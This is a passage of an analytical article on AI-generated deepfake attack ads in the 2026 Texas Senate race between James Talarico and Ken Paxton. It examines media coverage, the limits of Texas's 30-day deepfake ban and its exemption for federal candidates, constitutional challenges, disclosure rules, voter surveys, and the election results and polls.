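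Conservative coverage varied a good deal. The Washington Examiner called the NRSC video a "deepfake" in its headline. Its claim that the committee was using "James Talarico's words against him" was mostly accurate, since the posts were real. The Examiner also called the dress ad a deepfake and observed that campaigns were using AI almost exclusively for attack ads.

Blaze Media used nearly the same phrase about "King James", but it was much less accurate there. In its headline, Paxton hits back "with James Talarico's own words", and the page's short description refers to "real Talarico quotes". Someone who saw only the headline and description on social media would learn from the description that the ad was AI-generated, but not that Talarico never said God created six genders.

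The Daily BS, which approved of the dress ad, printed the song's lyrics, followed by Talarico's real statement that God is non-binary, and described his past comments as ammunition for Republicans. Next to a real quotation, the song could easily pass for a fair summary of his views, even though nobody would think he had written it.

Some national coverage treated the ads mainly as entertainment. The Newsweek article *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) opened with the six-genders claim as a joke, then explained that it came from a Paxton ad and that the scene was fabricated. Rahmanan suggested that getting people to watch and share such videos had become as important as persuading them. If so, even hostile articles about "King James" gave Paxton's campaign some of the attention it wanted. But readers also learned from them that the campaign had faked the speech,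 which helped Talarico make the same accusation in October.

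## The last 30 days: what the law allowed

In September 2019, Texas became the first state to make it a crime to produce and distribute political deepfakes. Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019) discussed that month whether such bans were constitutional. The Texas ban did not apply to the best-known AI ads about Talarico because they came out too early. Another section of the same legal code may exempt Paxton from the ban altogether.

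### What the ban covers

The ban is part of section 255.004 of the Texas Election Code, whose wording The National Law Review reprints. To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove five things:

1. The video appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality".
2. Its maker intended to deceive.
3. The accused intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
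4. The accused created the video and also caused its publication or distribution.
5. The publication or distribution happened within 30 days of an election.

The offence is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind of misdemeanor in Texas. It carries up to a year in jail, as KEYT reported, and a fine of up to $4,000.

The law's definition of a deepfake doesn't mention AI, so a video with a convincing lookalike could count. It excludes still images and sound recordings, so it doesn't cover Governor Abbott's blended picture of Talarico and Ocasio-Cortez. Someone who reposts a deepfake they didn't create commits no offence. A campaign that hired a firm to make its video might argue that the firm was the creator. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended the ban to AI-generated images, audio and text.

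The 30 days before the 3 November election began on Sunday 4 October. Press reports treat the ban as covering only the days before a vote, but the law's wording, "within 30 days of an election", could also cover the days afterwards if read literally. The dress ad came out 14 days after the primary runoff, so that reading would include it, but a prosecutor would have struggled to explain how the ad could influence an election that was already over.

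| What a prosecutor must prove | Dress ad | "King James" ad |
|---|---|---|
| A real person appears to do something that did not happen | Yes | Yes; Talarico made some of the remarks but never gave the speech |
| Intent to deceive | Doubtful, because the scene is absurd | Arguable, because parody gives way to realistic speech |
| Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Very likely | Yes; the narrator calls Talarico "wrong for Texas" |
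| The accused created the video and caused its publication | Depends on who made it for the group | Depends on who made it for the campaign |
| Publication within 30 days | No; released 147 days before the election | No; out by 8 September, 56 days before |

The dates alone rule out a case over the original release of either ad. It is less clear whether anyone aired or paid to promote an AI ad about Talarico after 4 October. On 31 October, KWBU illustrated *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) with an AI image of him from an attack ad, but this does not show that the ad was still running. There is no sign that anyone filed a criminal complaint over the Talarico ads or that a prosecutor brought charges.

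### A video that stays online

Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat running against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on 19 September about two of Patrick's ads that used AI videos of her, Leggio (2026) reported in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*. In a sworn statement, she said the person in the video appeared to be her but was not, and that Patrick had posted it to deceive Texans, injure a candidate or influence the result.

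When Goodwin complained on 19 September, election day was 45 days away and the videos were still on Patrick's X account. She argued that the ban already applied because officials would soon send out mail ballots and in-person early voting would begin 30 days later, on 19 October. If courts counted the 30 days back from the start of early voting, leaving "King James" online after 19 September could also have been an offence, even though Paxton's campaign had posted it earlier.

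Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the videos "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and said the campaign had not published or distributed them within 30 days of the election. The videos disappeared from X the day after the complaint. Goodwin's communications director said this seemed like an admission of guilt, but a campaign that believed it had done nothing wrong might also remove a post to avoid a police investigation.

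Goodwin's way of counting is hard to reconcile with the text of the law, which refers to an election. The state's official calendar dates the general election 3 November and lists early voting separately. She had a better argument about the law's purpose. Someone who voted on 19 October had only 15 days of protection from new deepfakes, while someone who waited until election day had 30.

Even with the usual count, it is unclear whether the ban covers videos posted before 4 October and left up. In defamation cases, American courts generally treat a web page as published once, on the day it first appears. If courts read the deepfake ban the same way, a campaign could post a video on 3 October and leave it up until the election. But the ban also covers distribution, and a prosecutor could argue that a sponsor who controls the account distributes the video for as long as it stays up.

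A sponsor who keeps buying airtime is in a weaker position, because each broadcast it pays for distributes the ad again. The same argument applies to paying for promotion on Facebook or reposting an old video. The earlier release date would not help much in those cases.

### Labels, jokes and intent to deceive

The ban has no exception for satire, and an AI label is not automatically a defence, but both matter as evidence of what the maker intended. A large label at the start of an ad would make it hard to prove that the sponsor wanted viewers to think the scene was real, while a faint one in the corner, like the NRSC's in March, would be weaker evidence against that intent.

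The dress ad had no label, but its absurdity would help the defence. Few jurors would believe that Citizens for Sanity meant to convince Texans that Talarico had really sung in a meadow. A prosecutor could reply that the ad was meant to deceive people about Talarico's policies, since the law does not specify what the intended deception must be about. That reading would turn a ban on fake events into a ban on false political claims. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false.

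A prosecutor would have had a stronger case against "King James", because only its opening is an obvious parody. Paxton's campaign could still argue that viewers would understand from the opening that the rest is parody too.

Before he ran for the Senate, Talarico proposed removing the ban's 30-day limit for deepfake videos. His bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, was written to take effect in September 2025. It would also have covered people who cause someone else to create a deepfake, so a campaign could not avoid the ban by hiring a firm. The bill would have created a lesser offence for altered still images, with a defence for clear labels and an exception for images that a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire. Neither the defence nor the exception would have applied to videos, although prosecutors would still have had to prove intent to deceive.

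The bill failed. It would have changed the heading of section 255.004, but the 2025 statutes in Justia's *Regulating Political Advertising and Campaign Communications* (2025) still have the old one. Johnson's 2023 bill, *S.B. No. 1044*, used much of the same wording but kept a time limit, which it proposed to set at 90 days. In 2026 that period would have begun on 5 August, more than a month before "King James".

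### Federal candidates and the attorney general

The deepfake ban is in Title 15 of the Election Code, which "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government", according to Public.Law's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*. A US senator holds a federal office, so on a plain reading Paxton could not have broken the ban even if his campaign had released "King James" on the eve of the election.

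State agencies take a similar view of their own powers. According to the Texas Secretary of State, the Texas Ethics Commission administers and enforces Title 15. A commission rule, *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders*, states that the laws the commission enforces do not apply to candidates for federal office. The Secretary of State's *Candidate’s Guide to Nomination and General Election for 2026* refers federal candidates to the FEC with their questions.

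A prosecutor could argue for a narrower reading of the exemption. It is at least 32 years older than the deepfake ban, and the next subsection is about filing copies of federal paperwork, so lawmakers were probably thinking of campaign finance reports. It also refers only to candidates, not to outside groups, party committees or a candidate's staff, so Citizens for Sanity might have committed a crime by releasing a video in October that Paxton could have released legally. No court appears to have decided the question for deepfakes, and Tuquero described the ban in an article about the Senate race without mentioning the exemption. The question did not arise for Goodwin, because lieutenant governor is a state office.

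A local prosecutor, not Paxton, would have decided whether to prosecute Paxton's campaign. In *State v. Stephens* (2021), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, held that the attorney general cannot prosecute election crimes unless a local prosecutor asks for his help. Under that ruling, a complaint about "King James" would have gone to a county or district attorney, perhaps through the local police or sheriff.

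This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but most local prosecutors in Texas are also elected in partisan races. A Democratic prosecutor who charged Paxton's staff in October would have faced accusations of interfering in the election, and a Republican who declined to would have faced accusations of protecting him. Any trial would almost certainly have come after the vote.

### The constitutional doubt

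A prosecution could also have failed because of the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly. When a law restricts such speech because of its content, courts apply a test called strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

In September 2024 the Court of Criminal Appeals used this test to strike down another part of section 255.004, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. The defendant, John Stafford, was a Democratic activist accused of sending text messages that seemed to come from a conservative campaign. McClure (2024) wrote for the majority in *Ex parte Stafford* that Texas had a compelling interest in preventing dishonesty that harms elections, but that this law also criminalized some truthful and anonymous messages.

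The court found several phrases in the law too broad. It faulted the reference to intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" because the purpose of political speech is to influence elections. The deepfake ban uses the same phrase. McClure added that citizens should not have to depend on the "sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors". Presiding Judge Keller (2024), concurring in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford*, objected that the law before the court could "criminalize parody and the use of pen names".

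The ruling left the deepfake ban in place, which is narrower than the source law. The ban requires an intent to deceive, concerns events that did not happen and applies for only 30 days. But it shares some of that law's weaknesses. The prosecutors' association TDCAA (2024) noted that the source law had no "requirement of materiality", meaning a misstatement did not have to be important. The deepfake ban has no such requirement either, and it does not exempt parody.

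Judge Yeary argued in dissent that the majority had read the law too broadly (Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, 2024). In his view, the law punished only dishonest statements about a message's source, whatever the message said. A court that took this approach might uphold the deepfake ban by reading "intent to deceive" as an intent to make viewers believe that the depicted event really happened. Obvious parody would then be legal. The court's membership has also changed. Keller and two judges who joined McClure's opinion lost Republican primaries in 2024 after Paxton campaigned against them over the *Stephens* ruling.

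Federal courts reached different results in two other states. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a synthetic voice of Kamala Harris, challenged a California law against deceptive election media that applied for 120 days before an election. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such material, because it conflicted with the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. California kept a separate requirement to label some AI campaign ads.

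Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, which, like the Texas one, carries criminal penalties. A federal judge refused to block it in January 2025. She found that Kohls was not at risk because his videos were obvious parodies, which the law did not cover, and that his fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. An appeals court upheld the decision that August. Neither court decided whether the ban was constitutional, so the case offers limited support for the Texas law.

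### Protecting voters and protecting speech

Supporters of a ban argue that voters can't protect themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told Common Dreams that there is "no realistic way for voters to understand they are seeing fake representations". The danger is greatest just before a vote. Paget's *(Synthetic) Stump Speech*, a 2024 article in the Fordham Law Review, describes a hypothetical fake recording in which a candidate secretly insults supporters and disavows popular policies. If it came out on the eve of the election, the candidate would have no time to disprove it. Talarico had weeks to prepare his answer to "King James" and a large advertising budget to spread it, but a school board candidate might have neither.

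Synthetic content also harms voters who are not fooled. Amy Kristin Sanders, a professor of media law at Penn State, says in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) that it "really messes with people's traditional sense of what they can trust". People who learn to be suspicious of videos may start to doubt real ones too. Zelly Martin, the communication scholar, suggested to Tuquero that a ban that starts 30 days before an election may come too late, because deepfakes will have done much of their harm by then.

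The free-speech objection is partly about who decides what counts as deception. A satirist who faces a year in jail if a prosecutor mistakes the joke for deception may not make the video. The ban also fits the harm badly because it targets a method of making ads, and a false claim is still legal if a narrator reads it aloud. The ban did not cover Texas PAC's false television claim about taxpayer-funded surgery, but the NRSC would have been at some risk if it had released its AI-generated reading of Talarico's real posts in October.

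A ban limited to videos that viewers would mistake for real recordings would meet much of this objection. It would still cover the fake secret recording that Paget imagines, but probably not the dress ad. Paget preferred disclosure to prohibition and proposed a public repository with information about the synthetic content in each political ad. Disclosure is easier to defend in court because it leaves the sponsor free to speak. But a repository helps only people who look an ad up, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that even a clear warning does not remove a deepfake's influence.

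### The failed Texas label bill

In 2025, Texas legislators considered House Bill 366, by Dade Phelan, a Republican former speaker of the Texas House. It would have required political ads to disclose altered media, with criminal penalties for leaving out the label. Hoodline's *Fake Hug Mailer Throws Austin Into AI Campaign Chaos* (2026), citing The Dallas Morning News, reports that the bill passed the House and died in the Senate over free-speech concerns. Supporters saw labels as basic transparency that would preserve voters' trust. Opponents feared that the penalties would discourage satire, memes and other protected speech.

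State law therefore still required political ads to disclose only who was behind them. Under the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, an ad that expressly supports or opposes a candidate must state that it is political advertising and name whoever paid for or authorised it. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), at least 29 states had laws regulating AI in campaigns in June. Most of these laws go further than the Texas disclosure rule, but require only a label. Many apply only in the 60 or 90 days before an election, and some are hard to enforce because they apply only if the sponsor meant to harm a candidate.

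A Texas law requiring labels on AI ads might not have changed much in the Senate race. If lawmakers had put it in Title 15, Paxton could have claimed the same exemption from it as from the deepfake ban. The law would have been more useful against the dress ad, because Citizens for Sanity was not a candidate and had not labeled the ad.

### Federal rules and television stations

Congress has not passed a law specifically about deepfakes in campaign ads. Paget found in 2024 that most federal bills on the subject had stalled in committee. In 2023, Public Citizen asked the FEC to use its existing powers to write a rule on deceptive AI ads. The commission declined in September 2024, saying that the federal law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses and that it would consider cases one at a time.

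That law forbids candidates and their staff or agents from pretending to speak or act for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. A fake press release from Talarico's campaign would be a clear example. "King James" attributes words to Talarico that he did not say, but Paxton appears in it and says that he approved the message, so it would be hard to argue that the ad pretends to come from Talarico. This part of the law does not cover independent groups such as Citizens for Sanity. The FEC needs four votes to act, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats, so a complaint that divides the parties can easily fail.

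On television, federal law gives candidates more protection than it gives outside groups. Stations must sell reasonable amounts of airtime to candidates for federal office. Section 315 of the Communications Act bars stations from censoring an ad in which the candidate's own voice or picture appears. Paxton appears in "King James", so a Texas station that sold him the time could not have rejected the ad as misleading or cut the invented lines. The US Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations are not liable for defamation in ads they cannot censor.

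Stations may refuse an ad from an outside group, and they can be liable for defamation if they run it. So Talarico's lawyers could have asked stations to drop the dress ad, though suing over it would have been difficult. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew a factual claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and courts seldom treat an obvious parody as a factual claim.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, proposed in 2024 that stations be required to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who became the commission's chairman in January 2025, opposed the plan. The rule would not have applied to ads that appear only online. X and Facebook can set their own rules for those ads, and can remove or label a candidate's ad as freely as anyone else's.

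## What Texas voters made of the ads

The law did not stop the best-known AI ads about Talarico, so Texans had to decide for themselves how much to believe. There is little direct evidence of what they decided, and view counts and angry posts online don't provide it. The better evidence is national, from surveys about AI in general and experiments with other videos, and some of it may not apply to Texas.

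On 31 October, three days before the election, the Texas public radio station KWBU summarised the research as showing that people are as uncomfortable with AI ads "as they are susceptible to believe the ads are human-made". That susceptibility limits the effect of the discomfort, because viewers can hold the use of AI against a sponsor only if they realise the sponsor used it. The station published a photograph of Talarico at a rally in Lubbock beside an AI image of him from an attack ad, a comparison that someone who sees only the ad cannot make.

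### What people told pollsters

In national surveys, Americans were wary of AI and expected it to cause trouble in the campaign. The Pew figure in the table comes from the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026), and the next three come from FiftyPlusOne. The last is from a Scripps News/Talker Research poll, which Rafferty reported in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026).

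| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, September 2025 | Americans | More than half were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content |
| Marist University, 2–4 March 2026 | Americans | 85% thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms |
| Siena University/The New York Times, 11–15 May 2026 | Registered voters | 35% called AI "mostly bad", 16% "mostly good" and 45% neither |
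| Reuters/Ipsos, 15–18 May 2026 | Americans | 10% said AI has a positive impact on society |
| Scripps News/Talker Research, published 14 October 2026 | Voters | 43% said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign |

None of these figures is about a particular ad. Marist finished its interviews a week before the NRSC released its AI reading of Talarico's posts, so the 85 per cent were making a prediction rather than reacting to the videos of him. The prediction was about the public as a whole, and people who expect AI to mislead others may not expect it to mislead them.

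The Scripps poll is more relevant because it asked people about their own experience late in the campaign, but such self-reports are hard to interpret. People can say that an ad fooled them only if they later found out, so anyone who still believed a fake in October would have answered no. The figure could also be too high, if some people counted a few seconds of confusion or wrongly suspected a genuine ad. And people who were fooled may not have changed their minds about the candidate.

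In the Siena survey, 42 per cent of Democrats called AI mostly bad and 14 per cent called it mostly good. Republicans were more evenly divided, at 27 and 22 per cent. If Texans resembled the country, the voters most likely to resent Paxton's use of AI were Democrats, who were unlikely to vote for him anyway.

A voter can tell a pollster that campaigns should not make deepfakes and still think a little worse of Talarico after watching one. Another might enjoy the dress ad as a joke and still vote for him. Polls that ask whether people approve of AI ads therefore don't measure whether the ads change opinions. To find that out, researchers have to show an ad to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups think of the candidate.

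### Noticing the AI

Commentators disagreed about how well voters recognise AI. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, Washington Monthly (2026) argued that voters seem able to tell when someone is using AI to manipulate them. The Pew and Scripps results are hard to reconcile with that claim. The experiments on fabricated political speeches described earlier were more encouraging, since sound and picture helped people spot the fakes.

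That finding may not hold for the newest videos. Loreben Tuquero, the PolitiFact reporter who checked the June ads, told the Southern Maryland Chronicle that most misinformation in 2024 was still text because AI-generated content generally did not look real enough. Experiments that used older deepfakes could therefore overstate how well people would spot a fake as realistic as the NRSC's video. The dress ad, with its floating head and wrong tune, is much easier to recognize as fake.

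An AI label can save voters from guessing whether an ad was made with AI, but most AI ads did not disclose their origins, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which draws on the Wesleyan Media Project's count of such ads. State laws still rely heavily on labels. Of the 31 states with election deepfake laws in June, 28 required disclosure, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026).

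Viewers may miss a label even when an ad has one. An experiment described in Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* tested two disclaimers, one based on Michigan's law and one on Florida's. As many as 37 per cent of respondents did not recall seeing any language about AI after viewing. People in a study presumably have fewer distractions than someone scrolling through a feed.

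Participants preferred a broader notice like Florida's for any use of AI. It tells viewers only that generative AI created all or part of the video. More states follow Michigan, whose notice tells viewers that someone has manipulated the video and that it shows speech or conduct "that did not occur".

Neither would have worked well on the Talarico ads. On the NRSC's video, the Michigan wording would have described the performance accurately but could have led viewers to think Talarico never wrote the posts. The Florida wording would have left them to guess. "King James" is harder to label because it contains a genuine quotation, altered remarks and invented lines, and a single notice cannot show which is which. On the dress ad, either notice would mostly have confirmed what people could see, without correcting the claim about Talarico's policies.

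### Whether the bad feeling lasts

Cailin O'Connor argues that viewers can keep a bad feeling about a politician even after they realize the video that caused it is an AI fake. If she is right, a deepfake can hurt its target without deceiving anyone, and neither a label nor a fact-check fully repairs the harm.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, in which deepfakes influenced even people who had been warned about them, are the best support for this. But they support O'Connor's claim only indirectly, because she was talking about emotions towards a politician and the experiments used fictional confessions. A realistic confession gives the viewer a specific accusation to remember. The dress ad shows a ridiculous scene, and a viewer who laughs at it may not form a lasting impression of Talarico's character. Among the AI ads about him, the surgeon ad probably fits O'Connor's argument best, because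 it associates his face with a frightened child and has no joke to lighten the scene.

The research foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and tested how voters responded. According to FiftyPlusOne, voters were "significantly more distrustful" of a video's content when it had a disclaimer, and more sceptical of its message. A noticeable disclaimer also made them pay closer attention.

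The two sets of results are compatible, because a disclaimer can make a video less persuasive without removing all of its influence. The consultants' study does not settle how much influence remains, because FiftyPlusOne gives no sample size and no measure of how large the effects were. The word "significantly" may mean only that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

FiftyPlusOne applied the study to the dress ad and suggested that the ad might make voters *more* sceptical of the claim that Talarico loves trans children. That goes beyond the evidence, because the study tested how viewers react when a notice tells them about the AI, and Citizens for Sanity did not put a disclaimer on the ad. Viewers who spotted the AI themselves might have reacted the same way.

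Even if O'Connor is right about the feeling, it may be too weak to change many votes. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that AI content is unlikely to have strong direct effects on voters' preferences, though weak or indirect effects are conceivable. Voters already see so many messages during a campaign that one more makes little difference, whether or not AI produced it. According to the article, AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate.

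In June many Texans knew little about Talarico, so an ad could more easily shape their impression of him, but Citizens for Sanity spent only six figures on the dress ad. By September his opponents were spending far more on attacks, and an AI video had to compete with weeks of ordinary television ads that made similar accusations. An opinion poll taken then could not have separated the video's effect from that of the other ads.

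Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), published by NPR after the midterms, described Talarico as one of the year's most deepfaked candidates. His victory is consistent with the headline but cannot prove it, because he could have lost votes to the ads and still won. It does make a very large effect in Texas less likely. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

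### Whether Paxton paid a price

Sarah Kreps advised presenting Talarico's real quotations without embellishment because, she warned, Paxton could attract some of the general hostility to AI. In January, Cornyn had made a similar argument about phony ads.

The experiments give this argument some support. The study that Engadget reported found that viewers distrust candidates who use generative AI in their ads, and the consultants' study found that disclaimers make people less receptive. Both effects depend on viewers knowing that an ad uses AI. It is unclear whether "King James" had a label, and viewers who thought the figure was the real Talarico had no reason to punish Paxton for faking it. Sponsors therefore have an incentive to make labels faint or omit them, because the backlash Kreps described would be worst for campaigns that are open about using AI.

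FiftyPlusOne also suggested that once an AI ad has made voters doubt a claim, they may doubt a more credible ad that repeats it. This would have been a serious problem for Republicans in Texas, because the dress ad came out three months before the much larger television campaign on the same subject. But Talarico denied the surgery claim in a paid ad, which suggests that his campaign did not think the June videos had discredited the claim.

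The Siena figures only partly support Kreps's view that left and right both distrust AI. In both parties, more people called AI bad than good, but the margin was 28 points among Democrats and only 5 among Republicans. A Republican nominee was therefore taking a smaller risk with his own voters than her remark implies.

The Los Angeles mayoral race is a real campaign to compare with the experiments. Candidate Spencer Pratt became widely known partly through AI videos, many made by fans, that showed him and his opponents in comic-book scenes. One video tacitly aimed at Pratt raised his own themes of homelessness and the Palisades fire in a calmer tone, and ended with the line "No AI was used in the making of this video." Washington Monthly called what happened to him a "pratfall" and thought it made sense that AI would make average voters suspicious, but conceded that one mayoral race is too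 little evidence for sweeping conclusions. As Axios noted, Pratt's videos were closer to memes than to deepfakes, so they are a poor match for "King James."

People who make campaign ads disagreed about whether AI was a liability. In March a source familiar with the NRSC's thinking called AI a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents had said, according to KEYT. The source was defending the committee's own video and offered no data. Campaign consultants were more cautious. In a 2026 survey by their association, 59 per cent used AI at least weekly, but only 15 per cent said generating creative content had been a valuable use of it, and 65 per cent listed deepfakes among their top three concerns.

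The same survey helps explain why Republicans were readier to take the risk. It asked consultants whether various uses of AI would be ethical.

| Consultants | AI-generated ad, disclosed | Ad made entirely with AI, undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 68% | 20% |
| Democratic | 56% | 11% |
| Nonpartisan | 41% | 6% |

Most Democratic consultants also accepted a disclosed AI ad, so the parties differed less in principle than their 2026 ads suggest. Very few consultants of any kind defended an undisclosed one.

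FiftyPlusOne speculated that such ads are not really for ordinary voters. It suggested that they spread among influencers who already support the candidate, and that they can bring in donations, followers and a national profile. If so, a sponsor could irritate undecided Texans and still consider the ad a success. This theory fits the dress ad, which got national coverage from a modest ad buy, better than it fits "King James", in which Paxton gave the spoken approval required for television ads.

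Citizens for Sanity also risked less than Paxton did, because nobody could vote against it and many viewers would not have known what it was. If they blamed anyone for the dress ad, they probably blamed Paxton, whom Talarico's spokesman named first when complaining about the group's videos.

To test Kreps's advice, researchers would have to show one group of voters the real clips of Talarico and another group the same words from an AI figure, then ask both groups about both candidates. The two studies of disclaimers mainly show that telling people AI was used makes them less trusting. That makes her warning plausible but does not show that Paxton would have won more votes with the real footage.

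### Doubting real footage

Nate Persily worried less about people believing fakes than about bad actors dismissing real recordings. Researchers often call this the "liar's dividend." Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim the video is fake.

The excuse works only if the public is already suspicious, and there are signs that it is. In Pew's survey, more than half of Americans doubted that they could detect AI content, so they are poorly placed to reject a false claim that a real clip is fake. Katie Sanders, the editor-in-chief of PolitiFact, told The Texas Tribune (2026) during the primaries that people who feel they can't believe what they are seeing "might be inclined to not believe anything". Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and that people may start to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

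The consultants' study offers a more direct hint, because its researchers put AI disclaimers on real videos as well as fake ones. If the disclaimers lowered trust in both, a false disclaimer can discredit real footage. But a politician's denial is weaker than an on-screen disclaimer, because viewers know the politician has a motive to lie. The finding therefore shows at most that Persily's mechanism could work.

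The Senate race offers little support for Persily's concern. With several AI versions of himself circulating, Talarico could have called genuine recordings fake, but he explained or regretted his old remarks instead of denying them. His complaint that Paxton had put "words in my mouth" came closest to what Persily feared, but the video he was complaining about was in fact a deepfake.

Voters can also dismiss a genuine remark without a politician prompting them to. They might do so with the line about hating Christianity if they first heard it in "King James". That would help Talarico and hurt Paxton, who had a genuine recording but gave viewers a reason to doubt it.

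Voters could look up a fact-check, but Persily also worried that this remedy is weakening, because Americans are losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and AI makes the loss worse. The more artificial media people see, the less they may be able to tell true from false, he told Axios, "and also the less that they might care". The surveys can't confirm that people care less. In Marist's survey, 85 per cent expected AI to spread misinformation about the midterms, but people can expect that whether or not it alarms them.

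## November 2026: the result and the money

Talarico won the Senate seat with 55.1 per cent of the vote to Paxton's 43.0 per cent, a lead of about 12 points and nearly 1.2 million votes. The Libertarian, Ted Brown, took 1.9 per cent. A partial count published by Newsweek on election night had Talarico at 60 per cent. Results are not official until officials certify them (DeGuzman, 2026, *Here's how Texas elections get certified, making results official*). Published totals for Talarico differ by about 2,000 votes, too few to change the final percentages given here.

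In a brief concession speech, Paxton congratulated Talarico and said, "I will be praying for him," Birenbaum reported in The Texas Tribune's live coverage. Paxton's campaign had released "King James" eight weeks earlier. Talarico takes office in January.

Democrats won every statewide office on the Texas ballot, and the other results help put Talarico's in perspective.

| Office | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead |
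|---|---|---|---|
| US senator | Talarico, 55.1% | Paxton, 43.0% | 12.1 points |
| Governor | Gina Hinojosa, 52.8% | Greg Abbott, 45.7% | 7.1 points |
| Attorney general | Nathan Johnson, 52.4% | Mayes Middleton, 45.9% | 6.5 points |
| Lieutenant governor | Vikki Goodwin, 51.7% | Dan Patrick, 45.6% | 6.1 points |

Hinojosa won by 7 points against a different opponent, and there were far fewer AI videos about her. So more than half of Talarico's lead probably had little to do with his particular contest with Paxton or the AI ads. Paxton received about 275,000 fewer votes than Abbott, the Republican governor, which means many of Abbott's voters did not vote for Paxton. Goodwin, the main target of Patrick's AI ads, beat Patrick by nearly as much as Johnson beat Middleton.

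### The polls before and after "King James"

In polls from the weeks before "King James", Talarico led 48–43 in Univision/YouGov's and 42–39 in the University of Texas's, while Paxton led 47–46 in Emerson College's. The table shows results from these pollsters and three others through the end of the campaign. Comparing each pollster's results only with its own earlier ones avoids mistaking a difference in method for a change in opinion.

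| Pollster | Before the ad | After the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Univision/YouGov | 27 Aug–4 Sept: Talarico 48–43 | 13–21 Oct: Talarico 50–45 |
| University of Texas | 5–13 Aug: Talarico 42–39 | 25 Sept–5 Oct: Talarico 50–47 |
| Emerson College | 9–10 Aug: Paxton 47–46 | 12–14 Sept: Talarico 47–46; 17–19 Oct: Talarico 48–46; 31 Oct–1 Nov: Talarico 50–48 |
| Texas Public Opinion Research (Democratic) | 21–24 Aug: Talarico 48–42 | 19–22 Sept: Talarico 49–44; 15–18 Oct: Talarico 51–47 |
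| Texas Southern University | 27–30 July: Talarico 47–45 | 15–19 Sept: Talarico 47–46; 21–25 Oct: Talarico 49–47 |
| New York Times/Siena | 19–27 June: tied 47–47 | 21–30 Sept: Talarico 51–45; 27 Oct–1 Nov: Talarico 50–43 |

Talarico's lead was the same before and after the ad in the Univision and University of Texas polls. The changes in two other pollsters' results were too small to be much evidence that the ad worked or backfired. Paxton lost a one-point lead in Emerson's polls, while Talarico's lead in Texas Public Opinion Research's polls shrank from six points to five and then four. Emerson's margin of error was 3 points for each candidate's share and nearly twice that for the gap between them.

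The Times/Siena poll moved more, from a tie to a six-point Talarico lead, but three months passed between the first two surveys. Talarico's first negative television ad and the surgeon ad both came out in that time. "King James" also appeared just as the campaign became much more expensive. Super PACs began a large campaign on transgender issues around 6 September, and Republicans held their convention in Dallas that week. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas Senate race from 8 to 27 September. A poll of voting intention measures only the combined effect of these events.

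The polls also underestimated Talarico. He had led the polling average for months, Birenbaum and Guo (2026) noted in *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns*. The Texas Tribune's final average put him ahead by 3.3 points, and five other averages put him ahead by between 2.6 and 3.7. His winning margin was nearly 9 points larger than his lead in the Tribune's average. The polls could still have tracked changes in the race accurately if their error was constant, but there is no way to know whether it was.

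The polling error more likely came from misjudging who would vote than from a late backlash against the AI ads. In mid-October, a poll by Beacon Research and Shaw & Company had Talarico ahead 52–46 among registered voters but tied 49–49 among likely voters. Turnout then exceeded the previous midterm record, set in 2018, by 18 per cent. A larger electorate than pollsters expected could explain much of the error, but not the whole victory, because Talarico also won over some former Trump voters.

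### Explanations for the victory

Paxton's record is the explanation most specific to this race. Cobler reported on election night that years of legal and ethical controversies had hung over the campaign and that the Texas Republican Party was divided over its nominee. Besides being impeached, Paxton had been indicted for securities fraud, though no court convicted him, as Fortune (2026) noted in September. His record could explain why he did worse than Abbott, but so could Talarico's money or unusual strength as a candidate. Talarico's campaign had raised $146 million by mid-October, against about $22 million for Paxton's.

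Talarico's accusation of corruption was also part of a national message. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, federal election ads discussed government ethics more in 2026 than in any of the last eight election cycles, and pro-Democratic ads were much more likely to raise it. Paxton's history gave Talarico more material for this accusation than most Democrats had.

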